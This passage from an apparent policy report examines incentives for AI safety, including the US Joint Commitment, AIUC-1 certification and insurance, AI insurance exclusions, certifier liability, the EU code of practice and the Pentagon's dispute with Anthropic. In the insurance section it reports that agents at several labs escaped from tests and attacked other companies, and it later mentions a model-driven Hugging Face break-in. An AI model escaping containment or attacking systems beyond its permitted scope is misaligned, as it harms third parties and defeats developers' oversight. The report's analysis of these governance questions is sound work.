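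When the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August to discuss how the government would review models before launch, it still had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter hosted by the campaign group ARI (2026). Some details of how the government tests a model should stay secret because they could help an attacker, but publishing the conditions under which it will hold a model back would not carry that risk.

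The government's testers may not be independent enough to be reassuring. Kahn reports that the head of the Commerce Department's AI centre resigned in July after about three months, amid power struggles over who should lead on AI policy. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that disagreed with a test result would find it hard to tell whether the centre's objection was technical or political.

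This history makes the Joint Commitment look less voluntary than its wording suggests. Its signatories had watched the government freeze a competitor's models that summer, and the official who chairs the task force now asks them about their progress. The history also gives the companies a reason to favour an industry body, because they would at least know its tests and procedures in advance. Hassabis called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call", and his proposed review period of up to 30 days matches the government's.

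### The Dumfries House Principles

Some of the same companies made further promises in Britain that December. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

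Microsoft is the notable addition, since it didn't sign the Joint Commitment. The principles cover the development and use of AI in general, whereas the Washington agreement covers controls on frontier models. They may be useful as a statement of aims that companies accept outside the United States. As an incentive, they add little to the Joint Commitment, whose signatories will soon have to show whether they have hired an auditor. The king who invited companies to adopt the principles has no export controls to use if they break them.

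## Insurance, certification and legal benefits for companies that take part

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment and the Dumfries House Principles got little in return beyond goodwill. Insurers, courts and governments can offer more tangible rewards, such as lower premiums, a better defence in a lawsuit or public contracts. These rewards go only to the companies that earn them, whereas avoiding a new law also benefits companies that did nothing to prevent it.

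### AIUC-1, a certificate that comes with insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard is for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing code. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements, covering matters such as human oversight and the protection of passwords and other secrets. Certification works as follows:

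1. A company chooses which agent to certify and hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The first was the audit firm Schellman.
2. The auditor collects evidence of the company's policies and controls and writes a report.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and difficult requests, many of them based on real failures.
4. If the agent passes, AIUC issues the certificate. It repeats the tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.
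5. The company can then buy insurance against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent.

Insurers at Lloyd's of London back AIUC's coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the limit at $50 million per customer.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company with a live policy. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. KPMG (2026) announced in August the certification of an agent that interviews its staff to collect their expertise. It listed the customer service company Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable among the other certificate holders. A KPMG principal told CFO Dive that testers had found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity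 from risks".

An AIUC-1 certificate can be narrow in scope. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what the audit covers. A buyer may see a certificate and then use a different agent from the same company, or the same agent with different tools. Companies can also meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

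### What a discount is worth

AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that certified AI agents could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

Suppose an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year on average and adds 25 per cent for its costs and profit, so the premium is $250,000. If an audit leads the company to fix flaws and halve the chance of a claim, the premium falls to $125,000. The company saves $125,000 a year, so the audit is worthwhile if the audit and repairs together cost less than that.

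An insurer can offer this discount only if it can tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose half its customers have a 1 per cent chance of a claim and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges each of them $250,000. That is twice what a careful company's risk would justify, so some careful companies go without insurance. The careless ones stay, because their risk would justify a premium of $375,000. The insurer then has to raise its premium, which drives out more of the careful companies. CSIS considers this lack of information the most fundamental reason why insurers struggle with AI, and a good audit would supply the missing information.

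Insurers have seen too few AI claims to know whether passing AIUC-1 halves the chance of a claim, or reduces it at all. The record of cyber insurance is also discouraging. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had done little to make their customers more secure. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

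For many companies, the premium will matter less than sales. Stan describes Lovable's certificate as an attempt to win over corporate purchasing departments, and Zeltser thinks demand from buyers is the clearest reason to get one. A single large contract could be worth more than $125,000. But as with guard models, if buyers ask only whether a certificate exists, the seller has little reason to choose a strict audit.

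The discount also goes mainly to companies that build products on other companies' models. If the model itself causes the harm, its developer may owe very little. OpenAI's standard business terms, quoted by CSIS, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately covers customers against intellectual property claims. Under those terms, a business that pays $100,000 a year for a model and loses $10 million because of it could recover 1 per cent of the loss. Insurers could still influence developers by offering lower premiums to businesses that use safer models, but they would need to know which models are safer.

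### Insurers that leave AI out

Most business insurance policies date from before the spread of generative AI and don't mention it, so they generally cover the losses it causes. Insurers are now trying to change this. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, drafted three exclusions for generative AI, and Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes:

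- One excludes injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation, from a company's general liability cover.
- A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another excludes injuries and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers asked for AI exclusions in 2026, and The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

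An insurer may get an exclusion approved and not use it. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. But by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked whether their policies had one, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that several cyber insurers are revising their policy wording after agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Traditional policies assume a human attacker, and it is unclear whether an agent counts as an attacker if nobody told it to attack.

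John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion would create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in this view. But Doyle's colleague Nick Studer made the good practical point that AI will soon be so much a part of ordinary business that nobody will be able to separate its role in a loss from other causes.

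An insurance exclusion for AI is a poor incentive for safety because it applies equally to careful and careless companies. It does leave a company to pay for its own accidents, which gives a rich company a strong reason to prevent them, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid. Exclusions could still help certification, since a business that loses AI cover under its ordinary policy has more reason to pay for an audit that lets it buy a separate AI policy.

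CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States. That seems premature, since most businesses are still insured under their old policies and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The claim could become true if the exclusions are common after the next round of renewals.

### Losses far above the limit

The $10 million example works because the insurer pays for the whole loss. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and its policy pays no more than $50 million, the average damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $50,000 of it. With the same 25 per cent loading, the premium is $62,500.

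A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year but cut the developer's premium by only $31,250. If the measure cost $1 million a year, it would prevent five times its cost in damage, yet a developer considering only its premium would lose money on it. A measure that reduced the damage from $10 billion to $1 billion would save the insurer nothing, because it would pay its $50 million limit either way. The insurer therefore has no reason to find out how far the damage could exceed that limit.

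A developer that a court held responsible would still have to pay for damage above its insurance limit, so a company with a lot to lose has some reason to be careful. But it can't pay more than it owns, and it may doubt that anyone could prove its model caused the disaster. Higher limits would help, but they are hard to get. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and CSIS reports that the money came from its own funds.

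Insurers keep limits low partly because one faulty model could cause many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy the $10 million policy for $250,000. The insurer collects $250 million a year and normally pays about 20 claims, or $200 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault leads each of them to claim, the insurer owes $10 billion, or 40 years of premiums.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. For catastrophes, it considers other arrangements, including a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. Because members would help pay for each other's disasters, they would have a reason to monitor one another, much as nuclear operators do through the Institute of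 Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Another option is a catastrophe bond. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors put money into a separate legal entity that holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose money, which goes towards covering the losses. Investors who think a developer has become more dangerous would demand a higher fee, so the company's risk would have a public price. The disaster is difficult to define, though, because a narrow definition could leave out the one that actually happens, and a vague definition would lead to years of argument over whether to pay.

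Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters and charge each one according to its risk. Developers would have to take part if they trained models above a certain level of effective compute. This would solve the problem of low coverage limits, but officials would have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and companies would lobby for a low estimate. Trout acknowledges that the government would have no financial reason to price the risk of a disaster that threatens humanity's survival, because no government could pay for one.

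### Certificates that count in court

A certificate can also save a company money by helping it defend itself in a lawsuit. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a certificate from a respected body is evidence that it did.

Several recent proposals would write this benefit into law. The state would set a level of safety and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether companies reach it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom turned a version by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters argue, much as advocates of self-regulation do, that private bodies know more than legislators and can move faster.

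Connecticut has gone furthest, passing a law in 2026 that creates a pilot programme. The programme will begin on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification is voluntary, and a certificate would help a company in court but wouldn't protect it completely.

Other attempts have made less progress, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also published:

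- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a body that the state's attorney general had accredited. It failed in the 2026 session.
- Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to the government. It had not become law by early December.

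The size of the legal benefit affects both how many companies seek certification and how much reason they still have to prevent accidents. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $5 million a year. A certificate that reduces that chance to 4 per cent is worth $1 million a year, and the company still has an expected cost of $4 million a year that it can reduce by preventing accidents. A certificate that blocks all such lawsuits is worth $5 million a year. Many more companies would want it, but once they had it, the threat of a lawsuit would give them no reason to fix a danger that the certifier had missed.

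A limited benefit like Connecticut's is therefore safer while nobody knows which tests work. But it may attract few companies, particularly if courts would consider a good safety record anyway.

### Who chooses the certifier

The essay's main objection to these schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Suppose one certifier requires $2 million of extra safety work, another requires $200,000, and either certificate is worth $1 million in court. Every company that cares only about cost will choose the second certifier, and the strict one will go out of business or lower its standards.

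The state could prevent some of this by withdrawing the licence of a certifier that was too lenient. But officials would have to notice the leniency before it led to a disaster, and supporters want private certifiers precisely because officials understand the technology less well.

AIUC has an even closer relationship with the companies it certifies. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares its position to that of the credit rating agencies, which rated risky investments too generously before the 2008 financial crisis, partly because the companies selling those investments paid for the ratings.

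AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. The larger their share of the loss, the stronger that reason is. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 from a certificate and had to pay a tenth of any $10 million claim. If it certified a careless agent with a 3 per cent chance of a claim each year, instead of a careful one with a 1 per cent chance, it would lose an extra $20,000 a year on average, which is less than its fee. If it had to pay half of each claim, it would lose an extra $100,000 a year and would be better off refusing the certificate.

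Outside oversight would help too. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC has partnered with the AICPA, the US accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, a widely used security report for software companies. The institute has a reputation to protect, but Zeltser notes that auditors who compete for repeat business and promise "fast and easy" reports have already damaged trust in SOC 2. The partnership therefore won't necessarily make AIUC-1 stricter.

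The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer would then risk its own money on each assessment, while a certifier that makes a mistake may lose only a client or some of its reputation. LawAI also argues that an insurer can have broader interests than its customers do. In its example, a fireproof house protects the neighbours as well as the owner. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street against fire does. An insurer that covered several AI developers would likewise gain if a safety method from one of them prevented accidents at the others.

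This is a better incentive than a fee for a certificate, but it only works if the insurer stands to lose a large amount. If the law required $50 million of cover, an insurer providing that minimum would lose only $50 million in a $10 billion disaster. Requiring $10 billion might stop developers from operating, because insurers don't currently offer that much. The plan would probably need a larger arrangement, such as a mutual or government cover. Cyber insurers had their own money at risk but did little to improve security, so the government might also have to set minimum safety conditions.

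### The EU's code of practice

In the European Union, a voluntary code helps companies show that they follow a binding law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

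The safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice requires signatories to have a safety framework, give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each model, and report serious incidents. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law, but must find its own way to prove that it does. The European Commission told companies that it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, while others could expect more requests for information. It could also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

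More than 20 companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law.

For the leading companies, signing the code may not have required many new promises. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety section of the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it finds relevant passages from at least five companies. It stresses that this doesn't indicate legal compliance, since a company can write about a measure without carrying it out. But the overlap suggests that the EU drew much of the code's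 material from voluntary frameworks, and that companies that adopted them early had less to change than those that had promised nothing.

The code differs from the earlier pledges mainly because it is backed by penalties. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

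The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer in the first four months. Investigations of large technology companies often take years, so it is too early to conclude that the Commission won't use its powers. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. CSIS notes that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI in July 2026 but left the general-purpose rules in place. Companies may still have concluded that the EU will delay other rules if they object strongly enough.

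The Commission's treatment of Meta, which did not sign the code, will show other companies whether signing is worth something. They will have less reason to sign the next version if the Commission questions Meta no more closely than the signatories. But the Commission can't be lenient with signatories that break their promises, or the code would become an easy way to avoid the law.

The law also has a gap because it mainly applies to models that companies put on the EU market. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

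### Tax credits and government purchases

Governments can also pay for safety directly. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that rewards are more realistic than mandates while US politics is hostile to regulation, and proposes several:

- a tax credit for companies' spending on safety research;
- a tax credit for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate, worth perhaps 10 per cent of the price;
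- priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for companies that lead on safety;
- a presidential medal for safety research, awarded to about three organisations a year.

The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed which projects were worth pursuing. Arbel thinks a safety credit could likewise influence how research directors assign engineers and chips.

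The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company might do it anyway. With a 20 per cent credit, a developer that relabelled $1 billion of its existing research as safety work would receive $200 million without making anything safer. Arbel proposes audits and doubts that companies would go to elaborate lengths to redirect a modest subsidy. But relabelling is simple, and companies would have a tax incentive to describe borderline work as safety research.

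The customer credit avoids this problem because it depends on the product instead of the budget. It could also be worth far more than any likely saving on insurance. If American customers spent $10 billion a year on a certified developer's models, a 10 per cent credit would save them up to $1 billion. Foreign developers would want the certificate too, just as foreign manufacturers once redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. However, the credit would reward safety only to the extent that the certificate measured it, and a benefit of that size would put enormous pressure on the issuer to grant certificates.

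A medal costs almost nothing and might appeal to researchers who care about their standing with colleagues. Arbel cites an estimate that the Baldrige award, a US prize for well-run organisations, produced benefits 820 times its cost. It is hard to know how much of that benefit came from the prize, since organisations that compete for it may have wanted to improve anyway.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

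Early in 2026, the US government used its purchasing power to penalise Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

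On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would label the company a supply chain risk, a measure normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified systems. OpenAI said the agreement included similar limits, though critics doubted that the wording was as strong.

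Even if the whole $200 million had arrived in one year, the contract would have made up less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The label was a much greater threat because companies that work for the military might also have had to stop using Anthropic's models. Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing can have serious consequences even for a leading developer.

The department reasonably argued that elected officials and the courts, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. It could have acted on that argument by buying from another company. Instead it went further and labelled Anthropic a security risk, which showed other developers that limiting military use could also lose them customers outside the government.

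Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the lawsuits continued. Anthropic still dealt with the White House despite the dispute, and its chief executive signed the Joint Commitment there in September.

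Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat, perhaps partly because its staff and many of its customers supported them. A company with less revenue or less committed staff might have dropped them. The dispute also weakens the case for purchasing preferences, because a developer that invests in safety to win government contracts is relying on future officials to want the same kind of safety.
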